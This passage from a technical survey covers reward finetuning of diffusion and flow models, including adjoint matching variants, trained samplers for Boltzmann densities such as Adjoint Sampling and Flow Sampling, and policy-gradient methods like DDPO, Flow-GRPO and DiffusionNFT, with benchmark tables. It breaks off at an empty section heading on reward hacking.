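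A more general loss allows the drift to be any smooth function of the control and accepts any convex penalty. The lean adjoint still works with this loss as long as the noise level depends only on time, as it does in standard diffusion and flow models. In some newer models for positive quantities or vectors of probabilities, the noise depends on the state, and the lean adjoint omits necessary terms.

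The tests of this failure are small. In one, the noise was proportional to the state and the target had three equally weighted modes. The lean version lost one mode at every dimension tested, from 2 to 20, while the version with the extra terms kept all three in the 20-dimensional samples shown. The other test used a 16-dimensional compressed representation of MNIST digits, and the extra terms brought the samples closer to the target digit.

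### Deterministic sampling, truncation and other penalties

Practitioners may also object to the very large noise at the start of a memoryless rollout and to the time that the backward equation takes in a large model. Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, remove the noise and add the control directly to the velocity:

dX_t/dt = v_base(X_t, t) + u(X_t, t)

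The path KL would be infinite here, so the penalty is instead ‖u‖^p/(pλ), integrated over time. The optimal control points along the adjoint state and has size (λ‖a_t‖)^{1/(p−1)}. If one step's adjoint state is eight times as large as another's, its control is eight times as large with the usual p = 2 but only twice as large with p = 4, so p = 4 spreads the control more evenly over the steps.

They acknowledge that this does not reach the tilted distribution. The size of the error depends on the reward. For a straight-line flow model of standard Gaussian data, the quadratic penalty is proportional to the squared distance each finished sample moves. If we scale it to match the KL penalty with β = 1 for linear rewards, then the reward −x²/2 gives a variance of 0.25 instead of the correct 0.5.

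Their other change is to compute the adjoint and the loss only for the last few steps. They justify this partly with a Gaussian example, in which the control is strongest in the second half of the run if the starting noise has a larger variance than the data. If the variances are equal, the control peaks exactly halfway, which gives little reason to train only the last step. The experiments are better evidence. Guo and colleagues finetuned FLUX.2-Klein, a flow model with 4 billion parameters, on HPSv2 for 500 updates with 20 sampling steps. Coverage measures how much of the base model's output distribution the finetuned samples still cover.

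| Method | HPSv2 (optimised) | Coverage | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.0 | – | – |
| DRaFT-1 | 45.8 | 0.08 | 25 |
| ReFL | 46.6 | 0.05 | 24 |
| All 20 steps, p = 2 | 38.2 | 0.26 | 346 |
| Last 3 steps, p = 2 | 42.2 | 0.31 | 65 |
| Last 3 steps, p = 4 | 44.9 | 0.22 | 65 |
| Last step, p = 2 | 41.3 | 0.38 | 32 |
| Last step, p = 6 | 47.0 | 0.14 | 32 |

Truncating to the last step made each update more than ten times faster and still gave a higher reward than the full version. Only part of the better coverage comes from optimising the reward less strongly. With p = 6 and only the last step, the method scored slightly higher than ReFL and had almost three times its coverage.

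Removing the noise seems to matter less. In a second set of experiments, on an ImageNet model with 675 million parameters, Guo and colleagues ran truncated adjoint matching with and without noise. With ten steps and p = 2, the noisy version reached an HPSv2 score of 31.9 and the deterministic version 31.6. Without truncation, the scores were 27.9 and 29.0.

### A penalty that changes over time

The tilted distribution may itself be a poor target. Beyler and Bach (2026), in *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, point out that tilting moves probability between unrelated kinds of sample. Their example has two equally likely clusters with variances 0.25 and 0.5, and a reward that favours points near a line through both centres. The reward is meant to flatten each cluster towards the line, but points in the narrower cluster already lie closer to it, so tilting also makes that cluster more common. At β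 = 0.1 its share rises from 50% to 57%, however far apart the clusters are.

Beyler and Bach multiply the control penalty by a weight w(t) that is large early in the rollout and small later, because the early steps determine a sample's coarse features, such as which digit it shows. This changes only the algorithm's regression target, from σã_t/β to σã_t/(βw(t)), and adds no computation.

If the weight is 1 + w₀ before a time s and 1 afterwards, the objective contains the usual path KL plus w₀ times the path KL up to time s. For very large w₀, the sampler follows the base model until s and tilts only the rest of the trajectory. This choice of weight intentionally reintroduces the initial value function bias, with X_s in place of the starting noise, to preserve what is already determined by time s.

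In the two-cluster example, holding the first half of the rollout or more close to the base model raised the reward without changing the balance. Holding only the first quarter had little effect, because the clusters had not yet separated. The other test used an unconditional MNIST model with average brightness as the reward, and a classifier to count the digits among 50,000 samples per model:

| Method | Brightness | Zeros | Ones |
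|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint matching | 0.176 | 18.0% | 3.4% |
| Weighted adjoint matching, s = 0.45 | 0.180 | 10.5% | 9.1% |

A zero has more ink than a one, so ordinary adjoint matching raised brightness partly by drawing more zeros. The weighted version made the digits themselves brighter. Penalising the distance each sample moves would also protect the balance between zeros and ones, but Beyler and Bach note that this would turn the black background grey, because the gradient of average brightness is the same for every pixel.

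They distinguish their method from truncation, which leaves the early steps out of the loss. Truncation can still change the model at those steps, because all the steps share one network. A large early weight explicitly trains the network to stay close to the base model there. They have not tested the method on large image models or on models that follow a prompt, and the user still has to decide at which step the coarse features count as settled.

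Beyler and Bach also ran into a numerical problem that affects the original algorithm. Training was unstable because the factors σ and 1/σ in the loss become infinite at opposite ends of the rollout. Multiplying the squared error at time t by 2t(1 − t) cancels both factors and leaves the optimal control unchanged.

### Whether the iteration converges

The guarantees so far describe the points where the regression can settle, but they don't show that it reaches one of those points. Each update also changes the rollouts that supply the next targets, so a lower regression loss need not mean a better model. Beyler and Bach add that a network with finitely many parameters can stop improving at other points, because it cannot change its control in every direction.

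Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Newton Matching for Generative Modeling*, study the sequence of distributions that training produces. Each stage of their method has two parts. The first draws samples from the current model and uses regression to move its velocity towards higher values of

R(x) − β log(p(x)/p_base(x))

where p is the current distribution of finished samples. The log term lowers the value of samples that have already become more common than they were under the base model. At the tilted distribution the whole expression is constant, and the update stops. The second part retrains the velocity by ordinary flow matching on the model's own samples. This leaves the distribution of finished samples unchanged but restores the relation between velocity and score, which the first part can break.

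Li and colleagues prove that every stage reduces KL(p‖p_tilt) unless it is already zero, for any step size up to a full step. Under mild conditions, the model converges to the tilted distribution from any starting point. Close to the target, full steps converge quadratically, so each stage's error is at most proportional to the square of the previous stage's error. The name comes from Newton's method in optimisation, which has the same property.

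These results assume that each regression is solved exactly, with unlimited samples and a flexible enough network. They also don't transfer directly to adjoint matching as used in practice. In the classification by Li and colleagues, regression onto the full adjoint state targets the exact Newton update. The lean adjoint only approximates that update, so the proof that every stage brings an improvement does not cover it, although both have the same stopping point. Ordinary adjoint matching also skips the retraining step and treats the current network as if its velocity and score still agreed. The paper is theoretical, and its worked example is a family of Gaussians for which the iteration reduces to formulas for a mean and a variance.

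## Training a sampler towards a density without data

All the finetuning methods so far start from a base model that has learned from examples. In physics, chemistry and statistics there are often no examples, only a formula for the density. At temperature T, a molecule takes up the arrangement of atoms x with density

exp(−E(x)/kT)/Z

where E is the energy and k is Boltzmann's constant. This is the Boltzmann distribution. A program can compute E and its gradient at any x, sometimes slowly, but it cannot compute Z. (Fitting an energy-based model is the opposite task, because there we have the data and have to learn the energy.) From here on E is in units of kT, so the target is exp(−E(x))/Z.

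A Langevin sampler with V = E has the right equilibrium, but it can take an extremely long time to move between a molecule's stable shapes, and it has to start again for every new molecule. A trained sampler uses a fixed number of steps, and one network can work for many molecules if it takes the molecule's structure as an input.

### A reward problem with a simple base process

Domingo-Enrich and Han point out that this is the finetuning problem with a Gaussian in place of the pretrained model. The simplest base process starts at a fixed point and only adds noise:

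dX_t = σ(t) dB_t, with X_0 = 0

Its finished samples follow a Gaussian, p_ref, with mean 0 and variance κ, the integral of σ(t)². At β = 1 the tilted distribution is proportional to p_ref(x) exp(R(x)), so the reward that produces the target is the log ratio

R(x) = −E(x) − log p_ref(x)

We can leave out the constant log Z. All rollouts start at the same point, so there is no initial value function bias.

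Training adds a control u, as in adjoint matching, so that dX_t = σu dt + σ dB_t. Let P_u be the distribution of this sampler's paths and P\* that of the optimal sampler's paths. Then

KL(P_u‖P\*) = E[½∫₀¹ ‖u(X_t, t)‖² dt − R(X_1)] + log Z

where the average is over the sampler's own rollouts. This is the reverse KL divergence, so called because the sampler comes first. Its pathwise gradient is

E[∫₀¹ (∂_θu)ᵀ(u − σa_t) dt]

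The adjoint state a_t follows the full adjoint equation given earlier, with b = 0 and β = 1, and has the final value ∇R(X_1) = −∇E(X_1) + X_1/κ. For example, if the target is a Gaussian with mean m and variance 1, and σ = 1, then ∇R equals m everywhere. The optimal control is the constant m, which shifts the end of every rollout by m.

### Differentiating through the simulation

The Path Integral Sampler, which Qinsheng Zhang and Yongxin Chen introduced in 2022, trains u with this gradient. The Denoising Diffusion Sampler, which Francisco Vargas and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a different base process. In the simplest form, that process is dX_t = −X_t dt + √2 dB_t, with a standard Gaussian start. X_t then stays standard Gaussian throughout, so p_ref is also the standard Gaussian. The starting point varies between rollouts, but a long enough run is almost memoryless, so its endpoint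 barely depends on where it started.

Both methods simulate every rollout forwards and then backwards for each update. Havens, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Adjoint Sampling*, count 1,000 network evaluations and one energy evaluation per sample per update. In their comparisons, they gave these two methods smaller networks so that backpropagating through the simulation was feasible.

The log-variance loss of Lorenz Richter and Julius Berner removes the backward simulation. For each path, define

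W = ∫₀¹ u·dX_t/σ − ½∫₀¹ ‖u‖² dt − R(X_1)

The first two terms are the log of the path's likelihood ratio between the controlled process and the base process. For the optimal control, W equals −log Z on every path. The loss is therefore the variance of W across rollouts, which is zero at the optimum and doesn't depend on log Z. The rollouts can come from any process with the same noise, and the loss treats them as fixed data, so training requires neither derivatives through the simulation nor ∇E.

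If the rollouts come from the current sampler, the gradient of the log-variance loss is twice the score-function gradient of the reverse KL divergence. The target is the same, but the estimator no longer uses the energy's gradient, and it still needs the network's output along the whole path. In tests by Havens and colleagues, the log-variance loss was less accurate than the Path Integral Sampler on a system of four particles and did not scale to thirteen.

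### One energy gradient for many updates

Adjoint Sampling, the method of Havens and colleagues, applies adjoint matching to the driftless base process. Since b = 0, the lean adjoint is constant along the rollout, so there is no backward equation to solve and the regression target at every time is σ(t)∇R(X_1).

The regression now needs only pairs (X_t, X_1), and even these don't have to come from the same rollout. At the optimum, paths with the same end point keep their base-process distribution, so for σ = 1 the state at time t is Gaussian with mean tX_1 and variance t(1 − t). Training repeats the following steps:

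1. Run the current sampler, without recording gradients, to get a batch of finished samples.
2. Compute ∇E once for each sample and store it with the sample in a buffer.
3. Many times over, draw a stored pair and a random time t, draw X_t from the Gaussian above, and move u(X_t, t) towards σ(t)∇R(X_1).

Before training has converged, the X_t in step 3 are not the states the sampler visited. Havens and colleagues prove that this substitution is harmless if each round solves its regression fully, because the round then amounts to replacing the control with one that is at least as good and taking an adjoint matching step from that new control. In practice, they stop each regression early and keep samples from older rounds in the buffer.

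Each update uses 0.002 energy evaluations per sample, so each evaluation is used in about 500 regression terms. iDEM, an earlier method that estimates the score of the noisy target by averaging over random draws, uses 512 evaluations per term.

### Choosing where the rollouts start

If every rollout starts at one point, the sampler can't use a starting distribution whose samples already resemble a molecule. *Adjoint Schrödinger Bridge Sampler* (Liu, Choi and colleagues, 2025) allows any starting distribution. Its target process is a Schrödinger bridge, which has the smallest path KL from the base process among all processes that carry the chosen starting distribution to the target density.

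A variable start brings back the initial value function bias, and a second network h, the corrector, removes it. The method alternates two regressions:

- It fits u(X_t, t) to −σ(t)(∇E(X_1) + h(X_1)), with X_t drawn from base-process paths between X_0 and X_1.
- It fits h(X_1) to −(X_1 − X_0)/κ over the sampler's own pairs of start and end points.

If X_0 is always 0, the corrector becomes −X_1/κ and the method reduces to Adjoint Sampling. Liu and colleagues prove that the method converges to the bridge if every regression reaches its optimum. For molecules, they start from a harmonic distribution, a Gaussian that treats the atoms as if springs connected them.

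Two methods from 2026 drop the corrector. Havens, Karrer and Shaul (2026), in *Flow Sampling*, pair each stored sample X_1 with fresh starting noise X_0 and fit the drift at (1 − t)X_0 + tX_1 to

X_1 − X_0 − γ∇E(X_1)

The first part is ordinary flow matching on the sampler's own output, which alone would reproduce the current distribution. The energy term pulls samples towards low energy, while added noise of variance 2γt per unit time spreads them out. The two effects balance when the samples follow the target density, but there is no proof that training reaches that point.

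In *Bridge Matching Sampler*, Blessing, Richter and colleagues (2026) also pair each end point with an independent start. They add damping, which moves the control only part of the way to each new fit. For a small peptide, they give the new fit a weight of 1/11 and the old control 10/11.

### Accuracy on particles and molecules

The usual test systems are clusters of particles that attract one another at a distance and repel one another when close. The energy distance in the table compares the energies of generated samples with those from a long Markov chain simulation. It is the root mean square difference between the two sets of energies, paired from lowest to highest.

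| Method | Energy distance, 13 particles | Energy distance, 55 particles |
|---|---|---|
| Path Integral Sampler | 18.0 | 228.7 |
| Denoising Diffusion Sampler | 24.6 | 173.1 |
| iDEM | 30.8 | 93.5 |
| Adjoint Sampling | 2.4 | 58.0 |
| Adjoint Schrödinger Bridge Sampler | 1.3 | 27.7 |
| Flow Sampling | 1.0 | 21.3 |
| Bridge Matching Sampler | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Random subsets of the reference samples | 0.35 | 0.57 |

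The last row, which Havens, Karrer and Shaul measured, shows the best score one could expect. On 55 particles, only the Bridge Matching Sampler comes near it. The older figures are less certain than they look, since Havens, Karrer and Shaul report 30.8 for Adjoint Sampling on the larger system, about half the original value.

Alanine dipeptide, a 22-atom molecule, is a harder test. Two backbone angles largely determine its shape. Liu and colleagues described the molecule by its bond lengths and angles and matched the distribution of each backbone angle closely. When Havens, Karrer and Shaul ran the same method on raw atomic coordinates, the KL divergence for one angle was 0.50, compared with 0.02 in the original work. Flow Sampling reached 0.03 on raw coordinates.

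The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, measures the error for both angles together. On raw coordinates it was 0.018 for Flow Sampling and 0.068 for the damped Bridge Matching Sampler, the reverse of their ranking on 55 particles. These figures come from separate papers but are probably comparable, because both papers measured about 0.24 for the Schrödinger bridge method. In Blessing and colleagues' tests, damping mattered more than the choice of method. Without it, the Bridge Matching Sampler scored 0.311. On a larger peptide of 42 atoms, both that sampler and the Schrödinger bridge method diverged without damping and scored 0.23 with it.

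The settings that Liu and colleagues list imply that training on alanine dipeptide took 60 million energy gradients. Ordinary molecular dynamics uses about one per time step, so training probably doesn't save computation for a single small molecule. The case for training is stronger when the sampler works on molecules it has never seen. Havens and colleagues trained such a sampler on about 24,000 molecules, using a neural network that predicts quantum-mechanical energies. They tested it on 80 new molecules from the same collection, SPICE, and 80 from a collection of drug-like molecules, GEOM-DRUGS. Recall is the percentage of known stable shapes that at least one generated sample matches to within 1.25 ångströms, and precision is the percentage of generated samples that match a known shape.

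| Method | Sampling steps in training | Recall, SPICE | Recall, GEOM-DRUGS | Precision, GEOM-DRUGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDKit (rule-based software) | – | 72.7 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Adjoint Sampling, original | – | 82.2 | 60.9 | 28.4 |
| Adjoint Sampling, reimplemented | 256 | 88.6 | 69.4 | 40.2 |
| Adjoint Sampling, reimplemented | 64 | 29.1 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Adjoint Schrödinger Bridge Sampler | 512 | 89.7 | 74.5 | – |
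| Flow Sampling | 256 | 91.9 | 72.6 | 44.8 |
| Flow Sampling | 64 | 90.1 | 71.1 | 40.8 |

The reimplementation by Havens, Karrer and Shaul weights the times t differently in the loss. On SPICE, this closed most of the gap between Adjoint Sampling and its Schrödinger bridge successor. Flow Sampling needs as many energy gradients as either, but it still works with 64 sampling steps, so generating its training samples takes up to eight times less compute. All the learned samplers, at their best settings, find more of the known shapes than RDKit does, but on drug-like molecules more than half of the shapes they generate match no known shape.

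### Missed modes

Like the usual finetuning penalty, the reverse KL divergence is only log 2 when the sampler misses half of the target. A developer can't detect even that from the training loss, because log Z is unknown. The missing mode also has little effect on the gradients. For example, if σ = 1 and the target is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at 0 and 8, the base process already produces the Gaussian at 0, so an untrained sampler with u = 0 misses only the one at 8.

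The reward gradient in this example is

∇R(x) = 8/(1 + e^{32−8x})

It is about 10^{−13} at x = 0 and 0.003 at x = 3, and only about one rollout in 32,000 ends beyond the midpoint at x = 4. The optimal control at the start of a rollout is 4, since half the rollouts should go to the right-hand mode, but the average regression target there is about 0.0004. Training on a thousand rollouts at a time would leave the sampler almost unchanged.

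Gradients also carry very little information about how much probability each mode should have. If the right-hand Gaussian held 99% of the probability instead of half, ∇E near x = 0 would change by about 10^{−11}. Blessing and colleagues note this weakness in their own method and in both adjoint samplers. They suggest that their regression still favours covering all modes, because its optimum also minimises a KL divergence whose first argument is the target process. During training, though, the average is taken over the current sampler's end points. *Two-Phase Rapid Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Simulators* (2026) makes the same point about the Schrödinger bridge method, whose paths can freely cross regions of low density but get no training signal from a mode that none of them reaches. On alanine dipeptide, Liu and colleagues found all the main modes in one half of the angle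 plot and missed a few of the rarer ones.

More noise in the base process helps the sampler explore. In the two-mode example, σ = 4 would send 16% of the base rollouts past the midpoint. But Blessing and colleagues report that large noise makes training unstable. Another option is to start from a better sampler. Havens and colleagues raised their sampler's recall on GEOM-DRUGS from 60.9% to 73.0% by pretraining it on RDKit's structures, although the method then needs data.

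Damping keeps a sampler from losing modes it has already found. With enough damping, the Bridge Matching Sampler kept all the modes of a 20-Gaussian mixture in up to 2,500 dimensions. But damping cannot help the sampler find a mode that no rollout has visited. To find new modes, a 2025 variant of the Schrödinger bridge method adds an artificial energy that pushes samples away from shapes already explored, but the user has to choose the coordinates that describe those shapes.

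Importance weights correct the proportions after sampling. Each sample's weight is the target density divided by the sampler's density at that point. *Fixed-point neural samplers on discrete spaces* (2026) makes the sampler's density easy to compute by dividing each molecular coordinate into bins. Trained on energies alone, its sampler matched molecular dynamics on two peptides. But weights can't restore a mode that has no samples. Li and colleagues also warn that training with the weights becomes unstable when the samples cover the target poorly.

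Duan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling via Stochastic Interpolants by Langevin-based Velocity and Initialization Estimation*, draw samples without training a network. They run Langevin dynamics on a noisy version of the target, where separate modes have merged, and then follow a flow ODE to the finished sample, estimating the ODE's velocity with further Langevin chains. These chains draw finished samples consistent with a given noisy state. For two unit-variance Gaussians at −2 and 2, the noisy density has a single peak up to t = 0.37, but the paper's formulas guarantee a single peak for the distribution of consistent finished samples only after t = 0.63. Between those times both distributions can still have two peaks, and this interval widens as the modes move apart.

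## Finetuning when the reward cannot be differentiated

Many rewards have no useful gradient. A detector that counts the giraffes in an image returns a whole number that stays the same under almost all small changes to the pixels. A human vote, the size of a compressed file and the output of a physical simulator also give a value but no gradient. We can still finetune a Langevin sampler run to equilibrium on these rewards, because the covariance formula uses only reward values. For a denoising chain, we can get a similar formula from the probabilities of the individual steps.

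### The estimator

Each step of a noisy sampler is a Gaussian draw:

X_{k+1} = m_k(X_k, θ) + σ_k ξ_k

The probability density of a whole rollout is therefore a product:

p_θ(x_0, …, x_N) = p(x_0) p_θ(x_1|x_0) ⋯ p_θ(x_N|x_{N−1})

The average reward is an average over rollouts, so we don't need the density of the finished sample alone. Writing ∇p_θ as p_θ ∇log p_θ, as in the Langevin case, gives

∇E[R(X_N)] = E[R(X_N) Σ_k ∇_θ log p_θ(X_{k+1}|X_k)]

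The starting noise drops out because its distribution does not depend on θ. For a Gaussian step, the derivative of the log probability is

∇_θ log p_θ(X_{k+1}|X_k) = (∂m_k/∂θ)ᵀ ξ_k/σ_k

If a rollout scores well, the update moves each step's mean in the direction of the noise sampled at that step. The states are treated as fixed data, so no Jacobians link one step to the next, and a program can process the steps one at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, each step is an action, the sampler is a policy and this formula is a policy gradient.

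### How much noisier it is

In the first section's Gaussian example, X = θ + Z with Z standard Gaussian, the loss is (X − a)², and θ − a = 3. The mean loss is 10, and the one-sample estimates behind the variances given there are

- pathwise: 2(3 + Z) = 6 + 2Z, with variance 4
- score-function: (3 + Z)²Z = 9Z + 6Z² + Z³, with variance 222
- score-function with the mean loss as baseline: ((3 + Z)² − 10)Z = 6Z² + Z³ − Z, with variance 82

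Even with the baseline, it takes about 21 samples to match the precision of one pathwise sample.

The gap widens as more random quantities affect the reward. If the loss is the sum of 100 independent terms like this one, each with its own parameter, the pathwise variance for each parameter is still 4. The score-function variance with the baseline rises to 3,844, because variation in the other 99 terms multiplies each parameter's noise. The same happens in a denoising chain, where the final reward depends on the noise at every step.

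### When the pathwise gradient is worse

The ranking can reverse if the reward is rough. Adding a ripple of 0.1 sin(1000X) to the loss above changes the loss by at most 0.1 and leaves the true gradient at 6, but it raises the pathwise variance from 4 to about 5,004. The score-function variance stays at 82. A neural network that scores images can have ripples like this, and its gradient at a particular image may then be a poor guide to which larger changes would raise the score.

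If the reward jumps, the pathwise gradient estimate is wrong however many samples we take. Suppose the reward is 1 when X exceeds a and 0 otherwise, and θ = a − 1. The true gradient is 0.24, but the pathwise estimate is always 0.

The pathwise gradient can also lose its advantage on long chains, because it multiplies the Jacobians of all the later steps and a few rollouts can dominate the average. The score-function gradient contains no such product, but it is still affected by the noise from every step, so neither estimator is reliably good on a long, unstable chain.

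### DDPO and DPOK

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) applied the estimator to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and called the method denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). The basic version allows only one update per batch of rollouts, because the formula assumes that the samples come from the current parameters. A second version, which did slightly better, reuses each batch by multiplying every step's term by the ratio p_θ(X_{k+1}|X_k)/p_old(X_{k+1}|X_k), where p_old is the model that generated the rollouts. It clips the ratio to stay near 1 so that the model cannot move far on old data.

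DDPO was compared with reward-weighted regression, which retrains the model on its own samples and gives more weight to those with high scores. Reward-weighted regression uses the ordinary denoising loss, which is only a bound on the log probability of a finished sample, while DDPO uses the exact probability of each denoising step. For the same number of reward evaluations, DDPO scored higher on all three rewards tested (small file size, large file size and aesthetic quality).

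Another reward measured how closely a vision-language model's description of the image matched the prompt. The base model never succeeded on some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Black and colleagues note that training on such a prompt alone would probably never have helped, because there would be no reward to learn from. The model improved on these prompts because learning carried over from easier ones.

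*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), from the same month, combined the estimator with a path KL penalty. Its update leaves out the term of the penalty's gradient for how θ changes the states that the sampler visits. Fan and colleagues also trained a network to predict the reward and used it to reduce variance when finetuning on many prompts. On 183 prompts, the ImageReward score rose from 0.13 to 0.58 while the aesthetic score barely changed. ImageReward is differentiable, but they avoided backpropagation because of its memory use and possible numerical instability.

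The estimator also works outside image generation. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) applies it to robot controllers that generate their movements by denoising, with rewards from the robot's environment. Finetuning only the last few denoising steps was often enough.

### Flow-GRPO

Flow models normally use a deterministic sampler, which has no step probabilities to differentiate. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces this sampler during training with an SDE that has the same distribution at each time. The noise level is σ(t) = a√((1−t)/t). In a text-rendering test, a = 0.1 made learning slow, a = 0.7 worked well, and values well above 1 ruined the images and left no reward to learn from.

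At a = 0.7, the noise is half that of the memoryless schedule. In a straight-line flow model of standard Gaussian data, with sampling started at t = 0.02, the starting noise and the finished sample then have a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.02 for the memoryless schedule. With a linear reward and a KL penalty, the optimum would therefore shift the mean about 15% less than the tilted distribution does.

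The other change is the baseline, which comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method for language models. The sampler generates a group of images for each prompt, and the estimator replaces each reward with

(reward − group mean)/group standard deviation

The group comparison avoids training a separate network to predict the reward. It also removes the effect of differences in difficulty between prompts, which would otherwise add noise.

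Liu and colleagues found that cutting training rollouts from 40 steps to 10 made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward, even though the finished model still uses 40 steps. For counting, the reward was 1 minus the relative error in the number of objects. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) improved from 63% to 95% on GenEval, and from 59% to 92% on rendering requested text. A model trained to draw two to four objects also got better at drawing five or six, improving from 13% to 48%.

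### DiffusionNFT

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, do without step probabilities altogether. Their method generates finished images with any sampler, rescales the rewards to numbers r between 0 and 1, and discards the rollouts. It then adds fresh noise to the images, as in ordinary flow matching, and minimises

r ‖v₊ − v‖² + (1 − r) ‖v₋ − v‖²

Here v is the usual flow-matching target, X_1 − X_0. The two predictions mix the network being trained, v_θ, with the network that generated the images, v_old:

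v₊ = v_old + b(v_θ − v_old) and v₋ = v_old − b(v_θ − v_old)

A good image pulls v_θ towards its own target, and a bad image pushes v_θ away. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best velocity at a noisy state x, if v_old is the exact velocity for the images it generated:

v_θ(x, t) = v_old(x, t) + (2/b) Cov[r, v | X_t = x]

So the correction is again a covariance with the reward, now computed separately at each noisy state. The images with low rewards were essential. When Zheng and colleagues removed the second term of the loss, the reward collapsed almost immediately. Training was also unstable when the latest model always generated the images, so they generate them with a running average of the model instead.

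In single-reward tests on SD3.5-M, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in running time. It reached 98% on GenEval in about 1,000 updates, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 95%. DiffusionNFT started from a lower score, 24%, because it does not use classifier-free guidance, a technique that runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Neither method uses the reward's gradient, so these speed-ups don't show how either compares with backpropagation. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends DiffusionNFT to generators that predict an average velocity over a longer interval.

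### Learned substitutes and critics

A developer can also train a differentiable network to imitate the reward and then backpropagate through that network. This is the usual way to use human votes, since finetuning needs far more ratings than people can supply. DPOK, for example, used 20,000 images for a single prompt. The approach also suits a slow simulator, because the developer can run it on a limited set of samples and reuse the results. However, Uehara and colleagues point out that collecting the data and building a suitable model can be difficult, and that this step is necessary even when an accurate reward is already available.

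Training on an existing preference model is a poor substitute for training on a reward that counts objects. In the FlowBP experiments, training on the preference model HPSv2.1 raised the GenEval score of FLUX.1-dev from 63% to at most 70%. Flow-GRPO trained a different model directly on the GenEval checks and raised its score from 63% to 95%.

A critic, which predicts the final reward from an intermediate state, can also reduce the variance of a policy gradient. If the critic is accurate, subtracting its prediction from the reward removes the variation due to earlier steps, and comparing its predictions before and after a step also removes the variation due to later ones. The critic in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) only supplies a better baseline for the policy gradient, unlike the one Clark and colleagues tried, so errors in its predictions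 do less damage.

This critic is a copy of the diffusion model with a small extra network that outputs one number. It works on the noisy latents, which the diffusion model is already trained to process. Earlier critics decoded a blurry prediction of the finished image and passed it to an image model. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5), the best of three such critics reached an HPSv2.1 score of 36.1, compared with 39.1 for the latent critic. The latent critic also took about a third of the time to compute its predictions.

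The following results are for 300 training iterations without classifier-free guidance, with the same number of generated images per iteration for each method:

| Model and reward | Base model | DDPO | GRPO | Latent critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, HPSv2.1 | 17.3 | 27.5 | 37.8 | 39.1 |
| SD1.5, GenEval | 15.6 | 54.6 | 58.9 | 63.9 |
| SD3.5-M, HPSv2.1 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 36.0 | 36.4 |
| SD3.5-M, GenEval | 20.1 | Diverged | 96.2 | 97.6 |

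The critic's lead over GRPO is small on the larger model. Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of images also leaves out the computation used by the critic, a second network about as large as the sampler that must itself be trained.

### Two estimates of the same guidance

In the framework of Lee and colleagues, methods with and without reward gradients estimate the same correction to the base model's score, ∇V/β, where V is the value function. Leaving the KL penalty aside, V is the average final reward from a given state. For a Gaussian step, Stein's identity says that

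E[V(X_{k+1}) ξ_k] = σ_k E[∇V(X_{k+1})]

The left-hand side can be computed from values alone, while the right-hand side needs a derivative, which we get by backpropagation. We can replace V on the left-hand side with the reward of the finished sample without changing the average. In the example with X = θ + Z, the left-hand side is the score-function estimate and the right-hand side is the pathwise estimate, and both average 6.

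Lee and colleagues note that DiffusionNFT does not fit their framework exactly, but its correction is closely related. For a straight-line flow model, the covariance in the formula above equals (1−t)/t times the gradient of the average reward given X_t = x. DiffusionNFT therefore follows the gradient of a smoothed reward without differentiating the reward itself.

Many gradient methods save computation by applying the reward to a one-step prediction of the final sample, which is badly biased at the early, noisy steps. Estimates from reward values are unbiased if the rollout runs to the end, but they have the highest variance at the late steps. Both kinds of method have tended to give less weight to the steps where their estimates are unreliable.

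Lee and colleagues argue that it is better to improve the estimates where they matter. For GenEval, they generated several continuations from each early state, because the early states largely determine an image's layout. They reached 97% with about a fifth as much training as TempFlow-GRPO, an earlier method. That fraction is an estimate because they took TempFlow-GRPO's results from a published graph. For methods that use gradients, they evaluated the reward's gradient at the finished image and gave the early steps more weight, which made HPSv2.1 rise faster.

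### Discrete diffusion

A discrete diffusion model chooses symbols, such as DNA bases or words, and these choices are discontinuous, so the sampler has no pathwise derivative even when the reward is smooth. One workaround replaces the symbols with continuous mixtures of symbols during training, but the reward must still be differentiable.

Score Entropy Policy Optimization (SEPO), the method in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods*, uses a policy gradient instead. The network in these models estimates ratios of probabilities, s_θ(x)_y = π(y)/π(x), where π(x) is the probability of the sequence x. Because all the probabilities add up to 1,

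∇log π(x) = −Σ_{y≠x} π(y) ∇log s_θ(x)_y

SEPO weights this by the reward and adds clipping and a baseline, as in the methods for images. The exact sum is over all possible sequences, but the network outputs ratios only for sequences that differ from x in one symbol.

### Comparisons at equal computation

When the reward is differentiable, using its gradient has usually worked better in experiments. The clearest evidence from a real image model is that AlignProp finetuned Stable Diffusion on HPSv2 about 29 times as fast as DDPO with the same GPUs, and that DRaFT had an even larger advantage on the aesthetic reward.

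Both comparisons used DDPO, which newer methods outperform. In the table above, GRPO gained twice as many HPSv2.1 points as DDPO on SD1.5 from the same number of images, so the gap between the best methods of each family is probably smaller now.

Comparing results from separate papers cannot show how large the difference is. On SD3.5-M, the best FlowBP version reached an HPSv2.1 score of 40.0, compared with 36.0 for GRPO and 36.4 for the latent critic. But the base model scored 28.8 in the FlowBP experiments and 17.5 in the others, and the experiments also used different amounts of computation.

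Lee and colleagues did match the computation, but in a two-dimensional problem with a known answer. Estimates that used the reward's gradient generally became accurate with fewer samples. When samples were scarce, a biased estimate based on only a few steps ahead could be more accurate than an unbiased one from full rollouts, especially if the biased estimate used only reward values. The estimates that used the reward's gradient relied on the exact product of Jacobians, which is easy to compute in two dimensions but is the main difficulty in a large image model.

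## Reward hacking and loss of diversity

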